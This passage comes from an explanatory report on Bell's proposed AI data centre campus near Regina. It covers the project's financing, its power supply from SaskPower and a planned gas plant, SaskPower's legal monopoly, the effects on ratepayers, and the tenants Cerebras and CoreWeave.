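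Phase one fits within that promise. Bell's net cost of $1.3 billion is 3.25 times the $400 million of yearly EBITDA it expects. The project should therefore slightly improve Bell's leverage ratio once the data halls are full. BCE described it to investors as "leverage-neutral".

BCE could afford the expansion too, if it costs what phase one costs and is built slowly. Bell's $5.1 billion, spread over the four years from 2027 to 2030, would be about $1.3 billion a year, the same as Bell planned to spend at Sherwood in 2026. BCE has shown that it can spend that much in a year and still pay its dividend. Prepayments at phase one's rate would bring in another $1.2 billion. But debt rises when construction starts, and tenants pay rent only once the halls open, so a fast start in 2027 would make it harder for BCE to meet its debt target that year. Ziply also needs more money in 2027. If the buildings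 cost $12 million per megawatt, Bell would probably need a partner or a much larger contribution from tenants.

In its third-quarter results on 5 November, BCE kept its guidance for 2026 and its debt target for 2027, and still described the 900 megawatts only as something it would explore. It has also been selling assets. *Bell’s data centre in Saskatchewan faces opposition* (Hudes, 2026) reports that BCE agreed in October to sell 49.9% of a new company that will own its wireless towers to La Caisse, a Quebec investment manager, for $2.45 billion. Maher Yaghi, an analyst at Scotiabank, expects money from sales like this to support more data centre capacity and a possible path to 1.2 gigawatts. The $2.45 billion would cover almost half of the $5.1 billion, but BCE could also use it to pay down debt.

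Bringing in a partner for the buildings would be consistent with how BCE funds other projects. It already shares the cost of its American fibre network with an outside investor, and Bell expects partners to develop the expansion's power plant. But partners would take part of the income, and a 20% return is the main reason for BCE's shareholders to want the project.

### What analysts think

Vince Valentini of TD Cowen, the most enthusiastic analyst Hemmadi interviewed, thinks Bell's AI infrastructure could pay for itself in as few as five years, compared with up to 20 for fibre networks and wireless spectrum. That is consistent with BCE's own numbers, since $1.3 billion divided by $250 million a year is 5.2 years. He also argues that a company with faster access to land and power than its rivals can easily sell the capacity, and that provinces may favour Canadian companies when allocating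 power. He considers the rest of Bell's business mature, with almost no growth.

Valentini called data centres the better investment "at least for now", and that qualification matters for the expansion. Phase one had a rare combination of 300 megawatts from the grid, a substation next door and two tenants who wanted the space quickly. The next 900 megawatts need a new power plant, and Bell would be leasing them while many other developers are also trying to finance large sites.

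Bell's decision not to buy chips is a good one, because its tenants will own the equipment that loses value fastest. Millen told Hemmadi that the decision also improves Bell's returns by reducing how much the company has to invest. Quartr's summary says Bell has no direct exposure to AI prices or obsolete technology, but its indirect exposure is considerable. If the price of AI computing collapsed, Bell would have financially weaker tenants during the leases and fewer tenants afterwards, and the buildings have few other uses. Hemmadi also reported that Bell may take shares, or options to buy shares, in its tenants and suppliers, which would bring back some of the risk it has avoided.

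BCE's share price halved in the five years to July 2026, and Hemmadi found that the company's new strategy had made no visible difference to it. In November, 24/7 Wall St. asked whether the AI project would pay off before free cash flow shrank further. That seems a fair question for 2027, when the first rent should arrive, but it is too early to ask it about the expansion because BCE hasn't yet decided to spend the money.

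### Is it the largest private investment in Canada's history?

The provincial government made this claim on 14 September, but not consistently. The Canadian Press reported the same day that the government called the project one of the largest in Saskatchewan's history.

After inflation, Bell's $50 billion project would be about as large as LNG Canada, the gas export project at Kitimat, British Columbia. Five energy companies approved LNG Canada in October 2018 at about $40 billion, and the federal government called it the largest private investment in Canadian history. Consumer prices have risen by about a quarter since then, so $40 billion in 2018 is equivalent to about $50 billion today.

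They were also at very different stages. LNG Canada's owners had made a final decision to build, while Bell has made one only for phase one. Sherwood is not the largest if only that phase counts. It is not the largest if all announced plans count either, because the backers of O'Leary's Wonder Valley put that project at about $70 billion over its lifetime.

Two days after the announcement, the radio station CKOM asked Harrison whether the expansion was a done deal, and he answered that the project "is going forward" (*Power, jobs and costs*, 2026). That is true of phase one, but most of the $50 billion is for the expansion.

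| Part of the $50 billion | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell's spending on phase one | $1.7 billion | Under construction, most equipment ordered |
| Tenants' computers for phase one | About $10 billion | Leases signed, computers still to come |
| The expansion, including its power plant | About $38 billion | Non-binding memorandum, no announced tenant |

Bell has firmly committed about 3% of the $50 billion. The share rises to about 23% if the computers for phase one are included, which the tenants have good reason to install because they have to pay the rent either way.

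Saskatchewan's largest project so far is the Jansen potash mine, which the Australian company BHP is building east of Saskatoon. BHP approved its two stages in 2021 and 2023 at a combined cost of about $14 billion, and has since raised its estimate for the first. Phase one of Sherwood costs less than that even with every computer included, and Bell's own spending on it is about an eighth of Jansen's original budget. "One of the largest" is already a fair description of the Sherwood campus, and Bell's claim to the provincial record would be true if it built and filled a few hundred more megawatts, which is less than the whole expansion.

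## Where would 1.2 gigawatts of power come from?

The Sherwood campus would have two separate electricity supplies. SaskPower will provide 300 megawatts for phase one from the provincial grid, using generators it already has, and is finishing the connection. The expansion would run on up to 900 megawatts of new gas-fired generation, which Bell would have to provide under the Bring Your Own Power principle, according to a provincial release quoted by The Canadian Press. Bell has said very little about the gas plant, which has not been built yet.

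Both supplies are large for a province of Saskatchewan's size. The table compares them with the record peak demand on SaskPower's system (3,910 megawatts) and with the company's sales in the province in the year to March 2026 (24.3 terawatt-hours), as reported in its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours.

| | Power | Share of record peak | Energy per year at full load | Share of yearly sales |
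|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | 300 MW | 8% | 2.6 TWh | 11% |
| Expansion | 900 MW | 23% | 7.9 TWh | 32% |
| Full campus | 1,200 MW | 31% | 10.5 TWh | 43% |

The shares of energy are higher than the shares of peak demand because a data centre draws almost as much power at four in the morning as at suppertime, while other customers' demand rises and falls. At full load, the campus would use about three times as much electricity as all of SaskPower's residential customers, and about as much as its entire "power" class of big industrial customers, which includes potash mines, pipelines and pulp mills. At an average load of 80%, its use would still equal 35% of SaskPower's sales.

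If SaskPower supplied the whole campus, it could have little capacity to spare on a still winter evening. It had 6,191 megawatts of available capacity in March 2026, but about 15% of that is wind and solar, which can produce next to nothing in those conditions. Without them, SaskPower has about 5,260 megawatts. The record peak and phase one would take 4,210 of those, and the expansion another 900. That would leave 150 megawatts to cover every generator that was broken, under repair or short of water. SaskPower expects to finish the 370-megawatt Aspen gas plant near Lanigan by the end of 2027, which would help, but other customers' demand is growing too.

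### The first 300 megawatts

When Harrison presented the provincial framework in August, he called phase one unique because SaskPower could supply it, and said later data centres would have to pay for their own power, BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported. The government also wanted to get the project going quickly, according to CJME, a Regina radio station. Phase one is therefore exempt from the framework, CKOM noted.

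Bell tells residents that these 300 megawatts will come from SaskPower's existing generating assets. Your West Central's *SaskPower packs the room with contractors and suppliers* attributes the spare power to two coal-fired units, Boundary Dam 4 and 5, which SaskPower had retired and then brought back. Each has a rated capacity of 139 megawatts, so together they nearly match phase one. The campus will draw the same mix of power as other customers, which was 48% gas and 24% coal in 2025-26, but without those units SaskPower would have had much less to offer Bell. There is a separate dispute over whether other customers will pay for the coal refurbishment.

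### What kind of gas plant?

Bell gave almost no details of the plant in its September release. On another page, quoted in Tammy Robert's *The AI Data Centre-Driven Privatization of SaskPower Is Underway* (2026), Bell promises that "an experienced operating partner" will develop and manage the plant. Robert, who writes about Saskatchewan politics, pointed out that neither Bell nor Moe would name the partner. Bell has also not disclosed the type of generator, the number of units, the exact site or the source of the gas.

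Gas plants usually follow one of three designs. A simple-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine, similar to a jet engine, that spins a generator. It starts quickly but turns only about 38% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant also uses the turbine's hot exhaust to boil water and drive a steam turbine, which raises the efficiency to 55% or more, but it costs more and takes longer to build. The third design is a row of large piston engines, which can be added a few at a time.

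The design determines how much gas the plant needs:

gas per day (gigajoules) = power (MW) × 24 hours × 3.6 ÷ efficiency

At full load, a 900-megawatt combined-cycle plant would burn about 141,000 gigajoules of gas a day, and a simple-cycle plant about 205,000. The Government of Alberta puts the wellhead price of gas at about $2 per gigajoule. At that price, the gas would cost roughly $100 million a year for combined cycle and $150 million for simple cycle, excluding delivery. For a plant that runs day and night, combined cycle is usually worth the extra construction cost.

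The closest comparison is the Greenlight Electricity Centre, a 932-megawatt plant that will supply Meta's campus near Edmonton. It is a combined-cycle plant, according to Bennett Jones' *Morgan Stanley Infrastructure Partners Acquires a 47.5% Interest* (2026), and its owners expect it to cost $4.6 billion, or about $4.9 million per megawatt. At that price, 900 megawatts would cost $4.4 billion, which is $1.2 billion more than the rough estimate based on phase one's costs. The whole campus would then cost about $51 billion, which is still consistent with Bell's wording.

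Bell's plan to build in phases favours smaller generating units. A first stage of one or two buildings might need 100 to 200 megawatts, and few investors would want to pay for a large combined-cycle plant that sat mostly idle while Bell looked for more tenants. Bell's partner could start with simple-cycle turbines and add the steam equipment later, as some power companies have done.

### Fuel and backup

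The Government of Saskatchewan described SaskEnergy's pipeline for phase one's on-site generators in March, six months before the expansion, and nobody has said whether it would be big enough to supply the expansion too. The pipeline probably wouldn't reach the large plant, which Bell plans to build farther from Regina. A house in Saskatchewan burns roughly 100 gigajoules of gas a year, so a combined-cycle plant at full load would use about as much gas as 500,000 houses. The plant would almost certainly need its own connection to a major transmission pipeline. SaskEnergy is the obvious company to build the connection, but neither it nor Bell has announced an agreement.

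The plant would also need spare capacity, because generators break down and have to stop for maintenance. If the campus needed 900 megawatts and the plant had three 300-megawatt units, losing one would leave a third of the computers without power. A fourth unit would prevent this but bring the plant to 1,200 megawatts. With 100-megawatt units, one or two spares might be enough, but the plant would burn more gas. Diesel or gas backup generators beside the data halls can cover a short failure, but running them through weeks of turbine repairs would be expensive. Bell hasn't said whether the 900 megawatts includes any spare capacity.

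A connection to SaskPower's grid would make this easier, because grid power could replace a failed unit and smooth out the sudden changes in demand when thousands of chips start or stop work together. Without a connection, the plant would have to follow those changes itself, probably with the help of large batteries.

Bell tells residents that the expansion will place no burden on the grid and calls its supply "non-grid power", which suggests a separate system but doesn't rule out a connection. According to CJME, Bring Your Own Power is meant to avoid straining the grid or using up capacity for exports to other provinces. If SaskPower had to keep 300 megawatts in reserve in case one of Bell's units failed, that would be a burden and conflict with this aim unless Bell's contract covered the full cost.

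The grid could also benefit from a connection. If a 900-megawatt campus used 80% of that power on average, its plant would have about 180 megawatts to spare much of the time. SaskPower already buys electricity from private gas-fired generators and has agreed to take up to 125 megawatts from five gas processing sites, according to its *Steel Reef Cogeneration Project*.

### How soon could it run?

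The plant could easily take longer to build than the data halls. Krugel (2026) reported in *Green light for Greenlight* that Greenlight's owners decided to build at the beginning of July 2026 and are aiming for startup in the second half of 2030. That is at least four years, even though the project already had permits and a customer. At the same pace, if Bell's partner approved a similar plant in mid-2027, it would start in the second half of 2031.

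Under Bell's planning application, construction of the new buildings would start in 2027, and phase one shows that Bell can build a data hall in about a year. A hall finished in 2028 might therefore have no electricity for three years. Meta is in a better position because its campus can also draw on its grid connection.

Smaller turbines could shorten the wait. SaskPower recently added a 46-megawatt simple-cycle turbine at each of two existing stations, and three of that size could run a first large building, with a fourth as a spare. But manufacturers have been selling turbines years ahead because of demand from data centre developers and utilities. A partner that already had turbines on order would be valuable to Bell, so the partner's identity matters as much for this reason as for the political one Robert raises.

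### SaskPower's exclusive right

Even with turbines and gas, Bell's partner couldn't simply sell electricity to the campus. Section 38 of Saskatchewan's *The Power Corporation Act* (1978), as consolidated to January 2017, gives SaskPower the exclusive right to "supply, transmit, distribute and sell electrical energy" across nearly all of the province. The main exceptions are the parts of Saskatoon and Swift Current where the cities run their own systems.

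Generating electricity is not on that list, although the Act elsewhere lists it first among SaskPower's purposes. *SaskPower Releases 2018-19 Annual Report*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, explains that companies can therefore generate power for their own use as long as they do nothing that section 38 reserves for SaskPower.

That exception is narrower than it sounds because the Act defines transmission and distribution to include moving electricity for one's own use. A company that owned both a power plant and a factory could still need SaskPower's consent for the line between them. Officials have enforced the rule even over short distances. The law firm Harper Grey describes a dispute that began in 2001, when the oil and gas company Nexen extended its own distribution line by a mile and a half. Everyone agreed the extension was safe, but the chief inspector cited section 38 and refused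 to let Nexen switch it on.

Bell would probably need consent however it arranged the ownership, unless SaskPower itself became the seller.

| Arrangement | What section 38 would cover |
|---|---|
| A partner owns the plant and sells the power to Bell | The sale, and the line to the campus |
| Bell owns the plant | The line to the campus, and probably the supply to tenants |
| A partner sells to SaskPower, which sells to Bell | SaskPower would agree to the purchase and remain the campus's supplier |

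SaskPower may give its consent on any terms it considers advisable, as long as it does so expressly and in writing. Section 38 doesn't set a test for applicants or require SaskPower to hold a hearing or publish its terms. The province can also make regulations setting conditions under which SaskPower counts as having consented, so each plant wouldn't need a separate decision.

Blakes' *Shaping Data Centre Development* says it is still unclear how Bring Your Own Power will fit with SaskPower's exclusive right, and whether the province will relax the consent rules. The law firm also reports that more than 30 data centre applications were waiting when Harrison presented the framework. If even a few went ahead, the terms SaskPower gave Bell could become the model for the rest.

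### Is this privatization?

Robert argues that allowing Bell's power plant would be "the thin edge of a very thick wedge". Private companies such as Northland Power, ATCO and TransAlta have owned power plants in Saskatchewan for years, but Robert says they could operate only by selling all their electricity to SaskPower. Bell's plant would be the first in the province to serve a private customer directly, and three and a half times larger than any earlier private plant. SaskPower could allow it with a written waiver, without a vote in the legislature or a decision by an independent regulator.

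Nobody has proposed selling any part of SaskPower, which is what "privatization" would usually mean, and phase one will make Bell one of its biggest customers. But the expansion would add demand equal to almost a quarter of SaskPower's record peak, and a private company would supply it. If other large data centres did the same, SaskPower could keep all its power plants and still end up supplying a much smaller share of the province's electricity.

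Robert's criticism of the process is stronger. The terms of a decision this large should be published, particularly those covering backup power, the sale of surplus electricity and who would take over the plant if the tenants left. But the legislature authorized SaskPower to consent, so giving consent would not get around the law. Neither Bell nor the province has announced a consent, so it is also too early to say that privatization is "underway".

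Robert also argues that Bell would have named its partner if that partner were SaskPower. That is probably right, but Bell may not have signed a partner yet.

The government's case for Bring Your Own Power, as Harrison put it in August, is that developers should pay for the power plants they need so that the public doesn't have to. That is a good reason to make Bell pay, but not a reason for a private company to own the plant. SaskPower could keep its monopoly by building the plant and charging Bell the full cost under a long contract. However, it would have to borrow the money and would be left with the plant if the tenants failed. SaskPower's *2026-27 First Quarter Financial Report* (2026) shows net debt of $10.8 billion and a three-month loss of $125 million, so the province has a practical reason to let someone else take that risk.

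### Alberta's written rules

Robert contrasts Saskatchewan with Alberta, which debated its rules in public and wrote them into law. Alberta enacted its Data Centre Regulation on 9 June 2026, giving legal force to a policy it calls "bring your own generation", according to Bennett Jones' *Alberta's BYOG Framework* (2026). The province's grid operator had already allocated 1,200 megawatts of grid capacity to data centres. The law firm Lawson Lundell explains that later projects can get access by committing to build or contract for generation.

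Alberta has also settled some matters that Saskatchewan's six principles leave open. Its grid operator can refuse a connection that threatens reliability, and in a shortage data centres have to cut their power use before homes do. Large data centres pay a levy of up to 2% on the value of their computing equipment. But Alberta's rules were incomplete when the regulation took effect, because the grid operator was still consulting on the detailed connection process. In *Connecting Data Centres to the Grid*, Slipp, Goyal and colleagues (2026) write that the regulation makes significant progress but departs from some long-standing regulatory principles.

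Robert is right that Alberta has been more open, but unlike Saskatchewan, Alberta has a competitive electricity market. Private companies there already build power plants and sell what they produce, so the province had no monopoly to waive. Saskatchewan could publish its rules without copying that market. It could make regulations under section 38 that set the same conditions for every data centre that brings its own plant.

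### Nuclear power as a later source

When Moe announced phase one in March, he said the grid had enough power for it and that more would come as the province moved to nuclear energy, according to Global News' *Bell Canada to build large data centre outside Regina*. He called nuclear the most reliable source of low-carbon power and a natural choice for a province that mines uranium. The government's energy plan from the previous autumn also includes data centres in its nuclear strategy.

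SaskPower plans two small reactors near Estevan and expects the first to be operating by the mid-2030s. Each would produce about 300 megawatts, so matching the expansion would take three, plus backup power during refuelling and repairs. A large reactor could supply all of it, but SaskPower says one would take 15 to 20 years, which means 2041 at the earliest. Nuclear power would therefore come too late for buildings that Bell wants to start in 2027. Wind and solar farms would be quicker to build and could reduce the plant's gas use, though they couldn't power the campus alone. The Pembina Institute's *Bell AI Fabric expansion is a missed opportunity for growth* (2026) objects to pairing the campus with any new fossil fuel generation.

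Switching the campus to nuclear later would also be difficult. SaskPower is planning its reactors for the public grid, so powering the expansion with nuclear would mean either giving up Bring Your Own Power or finding a private company to build reactors for Bell. Blakes suggests that a group of small reactors could supply a data centre on site. But the gas plant might be only a few years old when Bell switched, and its investors would expect it to run for decades after spending $4 billion or more.

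## Will other electricity customers pay for it?

Phase one could make other customers' power bills slightly lower or slightly higher, depending mainly on the price Bell will pay for electricity, which neither Bell nor SaskPower has published. Bell tells residents that the project won't raise their bills, because SaskPower will supply it from existing plants and the new revenue "helps mitigate rate increases for all customers". Harrison has made a similar argument, according to Policy Options, and says the deal was possible because the government decided to keep its coal plants running. But Robert says SaskPower is raising rates by 3.9% "to pay for the coal keeping Bell's lights on".

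### How a large customer changes other people's bills

Many of a utility's costs are fixed. It has to pay for its plants, its lines and most of its staff however much electricity it sells, while other costs, mainly fuel, rise with every megawatt-hour. A new customer that pays more than the extra cost of serving it helps to cover the fixed costs, so everyone else can pay less. If it pays less than that extra cost, the others have to make up the difference:

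change in other customers' yearly costs = (extra cost per MWh − new customer's rate per MWh) × MWh it uses

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $2 billion a year and sells 20 million MWh, each of which costs $40 in fuel. It has to charge an average of $140 per MWh. A new data centre then buys 2 million MWh a year at $90 per MWh. In one case, the utility has idle plants, so the only extra cost is fuel. In the other, it also has to spend $200 million a year to keep plants open that it would otherwise have closed. These numbers are illustrative, not SaskPower's.

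| Illustrative figures | Before | Idle plants available | Extra plants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $2,000 million | $2,000 million | $2,200 million |
| Fuel | $800 million | $880 million | $880 million |
| Data centre pays | none | $180 million | $180 million |
| Other customers pay | $2,800 million | $2,700 million | $2,900 million |
| Other customers' rate per MWh | $140 | $135 | $145 |

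The data centre pays the same $90 in both cases, well below what everyone else pays. If the utility has idle plants, any rate above $40 would help the other customers, but if it needs the extra plants, the rate would have to be above $140. A low industrial rate therefore doesn't prove that other customers are subsidizing the data centre. That depends heavily on whether SaskPower would have kept its coal plants without Bell.

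### What the coal plants cost

Saskatchewan would very likely have kept most of its coal plants running without the data centre. Harrison told SaskPower's employees in June 2025 that the province would run the plants beyond 2030. The government confirmed this in its energy strategy that October, five months before Bell announced phase one. The refurbishment programme covers 1,528 megawatts, about five times what phase one needs. The government wants the plants to run until 2050, when nuclear power is supposed to have replaced them.

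The programme's estimated cost rose from $900 million in late 2025 to $2.6 billion in SaskPower's rate filing, according to Policy Options. Rupen Pandya, SaskPower's chief executive, told a legislative committee in April that the real cost could be anywhere from half to double the $2.6 billion figure, or $1.3 billion to $5.3 billion (Legislative Assembly of Saskatchewan, *Standing Committee on Crown and Central Agencies*, 2026). That range excludes regular upkeep, such as the overhaul each coal unit needs every two years.

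Harrison defended the programme at the same hearing by saying that the alternative was four new gas plants at $2.5 billion each. That compares only construction costs, which makes coal look very cheap, and new gas plants could keep running well after 2050. The opposition New Democratic Party (NDP) says extending coal would cost $26 billion. Regina radio station 620 CKRM reported that Harrison has said the difference is 25 years of maintenance, operation and salaries. Any power plant has costs like these, so neither figure shows which option is cheaper. A comparison of each option's lifetime costs would help, but SaskPower didn't provide one for the rate review, according to Liebenberg in *Opposition critical of provincial government after release of SaskPower rate application report*.

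The published costs don't support what Aleana Young, the NDP's critic for SaskPower, told Liebenberg: that the government's choice would at least double people's bills. Repaying $2.6 billion over 24 years at 5% interest would take about $190 million a year. SaskPower sold $724 million of electricity in the province in the spring quarter of 2026, or about $2.9 billion a year at that pace, so the repayments would add 6% or 7% to that. Even the NDP's full $26 billion comes to about $1 billion a year, roughly a third of sales, and SaskPower already pays many of those costs.

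Phase one's proportional share of the refurbishment would be about $37 million a year, or $18 per MWh if the campus ran at 80% of capacity. Fuel and purchased power cost SaskPower about $46 per MWh on average, based on its 2026-27 budget and last year's sales. Bell would therefore need to pay around $64 per MWh to cover its share of the refurbishment, fuel and purchased power, and more to cover upkeep and the grid.

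Carbon pricing could raise that further. SaskPower recorded $115 million of industrial carbon costs in the spring quarter. At that pace, the total would be about $460 million a year, or $19 per MWh sold, and coal would account for a larger share of the cost than of the electricity. Harrison told the committee that the industrial carbon tax "is not coming back", and SaskPower assumes the same in its rate application.

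For the first few years, the evidence favours Bell and Harrison. SaskPower restarted Boundary Dam 4, one of the two units linked to phase one's supply, for $7.6 million, far less than the cost of a new plant. But refurbishing a unit to last until 2050 takes much more work than restarting it. SaskPower doesn't expect to finish assessing that unit and its neighbours until April 2027, so the cost of supplying Bell for ten years or more is still uncertain.

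A court could also disrupt the plan. Two environmental groups and three individuals have challenged the coal extension, and the Saskatchewan Court of Appeal reserved its decision in September (Perez, 2026, *Coal extension challenge awaits Court of Appeal decision*). One of the groups, the Saskatchewan Environmental Society, has warned that the extension could cost taxpayers and SaskPower's customers billions of dollars (Perez, 2026, *Environmental group warns coal plan could cost SaskPower customers billions*).

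### SaskPower's rate increases

SaskPower applied to raise its rates by an average of 3.9% on 1 February 2026 and by another 3.9% a year later. It said it needed to refurbish its coal plants, expand its lines and modernize the grid, and that each increase would cost the average household about $5 a month. The first increase took effect on an interim basis while the Saskatchewan Rate Review Panel, an advisory body, examined the application. 620 CKRM reported that an association of 20 large power users, including mines and manufacturers, opposed both increases.

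SaskPower didn't name Bell directly in the application, according to Policy Options, but its financial forecast relies on selling power to the campus. According to CJME, the panel said on 28 August that SaskPower's forecast for 2026-27 had improved partly because of expected sales to Bell, and that the panel's consultant considered the timing of that revenue uncertain. The 2026-27 financial year ends on 31 March 2027. If the first data hall opens in May or June 2027, which would still meet Bell's schedule, SaskPower may earn little from it in that financial year.

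The panel endorsed the 2026 increase but postponed its recommendation for 2027. It warned customers that the 2027 increase might need to be 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points higher than SaskPower had requested, for a total of as much as 6.4%. That would cost the average household about $8 a month. The panel blamed rising capital and operating costs, more expensive fuel, falling export revenue and uncertainty about carbon charges. It asked SaskPower for updated finances by 2 November, including expected revenue from Bell.

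Cabinet makes the final decision after the panel reports, according to SaskPower's *2026 and 2027 rate increases*. As of early December, there was no recommendation for 2027. Robert (2026) reports in *Bell AI Has Contracts. SaskPower Has A Pencil* that Harrison had extended the deadline to 31 January, the day before the increase is due.

None of this shows that Bell caused the increases. The first took effect before Bell announced the project, and SaskPower says it lost $114 million in 2025-26, before the campus had bought any significant amount of power. During the review, SaskPower raised its forecast loss from $147 million to $187 million, largely because it expected to sell less electricity in the province and pay more for fuel and purchased power, 620 CKRM reported. The effect of lower sales supports Bell's argument that a big new customer can help.

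Bell's payments could lower other customers' bills by only a limited amount, though. A 3.9% rate increase brings SaskPower about $113 million a year. At 80% of capacity, phase one would use about 2.1 million MWh a year, so Bell would have to pay about $54 per MWh more than the cost of serving it to replace that revenue. If Bell paid $10 per MWh more than that cost, SaskPower would gain $21 million a year, which would save the average household about 90 cents a month if all customers shared it in proportion to their bills. If Bell paid $10 per MWh less than the cost, the household's bill would rise by the same amount.

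### What rate will Bell pay?

Saskatchewan normally sells electricity to large industrial users at a posted rate, but neither SaskPower nor Bell has said whether Bell will pay it. On 2 July the NDP sent SaskPower 30 questions, including whether Bell had a negotiated rate, a discount, a price cap or any guarantees (Cairns, 2026, *NDP pens letter to SaskPower CEO on Bell AI data centre*). Young said the party had already sought answers through committees, ministries and freedom of information requests without success.

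Companies often have good reasons to keep a negotiated price secret, but those reasons are weak if Bell is paying the standard rate. SaskPower could confirm that without revealing anything that isn't already public. If Bell has a special rate, the public has a stronger interest in seeing it, because other customers would cover any shortfall. A discount would mostly benefit Cerebras and CoreWeave, since Bell's leases pass the cost of electricity on to them.

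### Who pays for the power line, fibre and gas pipeline?

Beveridge counts the Crown corporations' work on the campus's power, fibre and gas connections as a significant public contribution. Bell says it will "bear its own utility connection costs". The Crown corporations could do the work and Bell could still pay for it, because utilities often build a connection and bill the customer. SaskPower reported that higher "customer contributions", which include such payments, increased its other revenue in 2025-26.

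The published documents don't show how much Bell is paying for each connection. SaskPower budgeted $1.06 billion in 2026-27 for a category covering growth, compliance and customer connections, but gave the committee no separate figure for Bell. The electrical connection, at least, should be fairly cheap. Moe said one reason for choosing the site was that "the power is there", so SaskPower didn't have to build a long transmission line, 620 CKRM reported.

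It is harder to tell who will pay for the gas pipeline. If it serves only the campus, Bell can reasonably pay for all of it. If SaskEnergy makes it bigger to serve other customers, or has to strengthen its main network, it could pass part of the cost on to its other customers. SaskEnergy raised its gas transportation and storage rates by just over 3% in April 2025 to help expand its transmission system and meet growing demand. SaskTel, not power customers, would bear any shortfall on the fibre.

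### What if the tenants leave?

Bell's leases require its tenants to keep paying rent, which protects Bell but not SaskPower. If the computers stopped running, SaskPower would lose most of its revenue from the campus unless its own contract included a minimum payment. Utilities commonly charge large customers for the capacity they reserve as well as the energy they use, and some require a deposit or an exit fee. SaskPower hasn't said which of these protections it has.

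In the illustrative example, if the utility had served the data centre from idle plants and then lost it, other customers would go back to paying $140 per MWh, as they did before it connected. If the utility had taken on $200 million a year of extra plant costs, they would pay $150.

SaskPower could probably find other buyers for 300 megawatts. The Jansen potash mine will need about that much at full production, according to Policy Options, and SaskPower can also export power to its neighbours. The greater risk is that the AI industry shrinks just as several other large customers cut back, which would leave SaskPower with few buyers for the power from plants it had paid to refurbish.

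### Could the expansion affect other customers?

paNOW's *Premier Moe says Sask. families won’t pay* (2026) quotes Moe as saying of the expansion's electricity on 17 September, "Saskatchewan families aren't going to pay for it." If Bell and its partners pay for the new gas plant, its construction cost shouldn't appear on SaskPower's bills, but the plant could still affect other customers indirectly.

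The project would probably have little effect on the price of gas. Harrison told the committee that Saskatchewan imports 90% to 92% of its gas, so the price depends on a much larger market. Western Canada produces close to 20 million gigajoules a day, and a 900-megawatt plant would burn about 1% of that or less. Exports of liquefied natural gas are a bigger concern, because they could pull prices in western Canada towards world prices, which Harrison said were more than ten times higher. SaskPower generates nearly half its electricity from gas, so such a rise would affect its customers even if Bell didn't build the data centre.

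Competition for equipment and workers could matter more. Pandya told the committee that adding 300 megawatts of combined-cycle gas generation would take about seven years, mostly because of the wait for turbines and generators. SaskPower plans to build more gas plants, and Bell's partner would need the same machines and many of the same tradespeople.

The most direct risk to other customers is backup power, if the campus relies on the grid when its own generators fail. At the price of SaskPower's new Aspen gas plant, 300 megawatts of reserve capacity would cost about $1.4 billion, or $90 million a year over 30 years at 5% interest. Simpler backup turbines would be cheaper, and SaskPower might have some capacity to spare at times. But if Bell paid only for the electricity it used during breakdowns, other customers would pay for almost all of the reserve capacity. A fair backup contract would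 charge Bell for the reserved megawatts every month, whether or not it used them.

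## Who will use the computers, and in what sense is the project "sovereign"?

American companies will own and run all the computers in phase one. Cerebras is leasing 160 of the 300 megawatts, and CoreWeave is leasing the other 140. Both sell computing power to other companies, so most of the campus's users will be their customers, who could be almost anywhere. Bell and the federal and provincial governments have described the project in terms of sovereignty. The word fits the land and the building, which a Canadian company controls, but a US court could order either tenant to hand over data it holds at the site.

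### Cerebras and CoreWeave as tenants

People in the industry call both companies "neoclouds", meaning young cloud companies that mainly rent out AI computing. Cerebras, based in Sunnyvale, California, sells wafer-sized processors and runs its own cloud service. Its large Toronto staff writes much of the software that controls the hardware. In 2026 Cerebras agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of inference, as Hemmadi reported in March, and reached a deal for Amazon's cloud business to use its chips. OpenAI's order is more than four times what Cerebras is leasing at Sherwood, so it alone could fill both halls, but Cerebras has not said which customers it will serve from there.

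CoreWeave, based in Livingston, New Jersey, rents Nvidia GPUs to clients such as Microsoft and OpenAI. It opened its first Canadian data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, in 2025. The centre's main user is Cohere, a Toronto company that makes language models.

| | Cerebras | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Power at Sherwood | 160 MW | 140 MW |
| Large customers or partners | OpenAI, Amazon | Microsoft, OpenAI |
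| Lease length | Ten years, if the Canadian lease in its securities filing is for Sherwood | Not public |

Bibic told Hemmadi that Bell looks for "well-capitalized" tenants, but neither CoreWeave nor Cerebras is as safe as a company like Microsoft. CoreWeave had a net loss of US$863 million on revenue of US$1.9 billion in 2024, according to its 2025 share prospectus, and 62% of that revenue came from Microsoft. It also borrows heavily to buy chips. Cerebras got 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024 from G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, according to a prospectus it later withdrew. The OpenAI deal reduces Cerebras's dependence on G42 but makes it depend on another very large customer.

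OpenAI buys from both tenants, so if it cut its spending sharply, both could have trouble paying rent at the same time. Short customer contracts are another risk. According to CoreWeave's prospectus, its customers typically signed up for two to five years, so a tenant with a ten-year lease would have to resell its capacity at least once, probably with newer chips.

A tenant's situation can change quickly. Groq, another American chip company, was the anchor tenant of Bell's first AI data centre, in Kamloops, when it effectively sold itself to Nvidia in December 2025. Hemmadi still described Groq as the anchor tenant in July 2026.

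Cerebras and CoreWeave will probably pay reliably for the first few years. AI computing is so scarce that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price", Ali Asaria of the startup Transformer Lab said in an interview for *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026). If one tenant failed in 2028, Bell could probably find another quickly. The 2030s are much harder to predict. If the American parent companies did not guarantee the leases, Bell might only be able to collect from a Canadian subsidiary with few assets.

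### Has Bell found a tenant for the expansion?

Bell had not announced a tenant for the expansion as of early December 2026. Canadian companies alone are unlikely to fill its 900 megawatts soon, because that is three times the country's current AI data centre capacity, which Boston Consulting Group puts at about 300 megawatts in an estimate Nichols cites. Cerebras or CoreWeave could take more space. In 2025 Bell was also pursuing the largest cloud providers, and Bibic told The Logic that these companies would "need to provide sovereign solutions to their Canadian customers". Amazon, Microsoft or Google would be much more likely than a neocloud to keep paying, but each is also another American company. The province's six principles require Canadian ownership of the data centre but do not cover the nationality of its tenants.

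### Five things that "sovereign" can mean

People use the word for several different things, and phase one is Canadian in only some of them.

| Question | Phase one |
|---|---|
| Who owns the building? | Bell, a Canadian company |
| Who owns the computers? | Cerebras and CoreWeave, both American |
| Who controls the software? | The tenants, along with customers who run their own programs |
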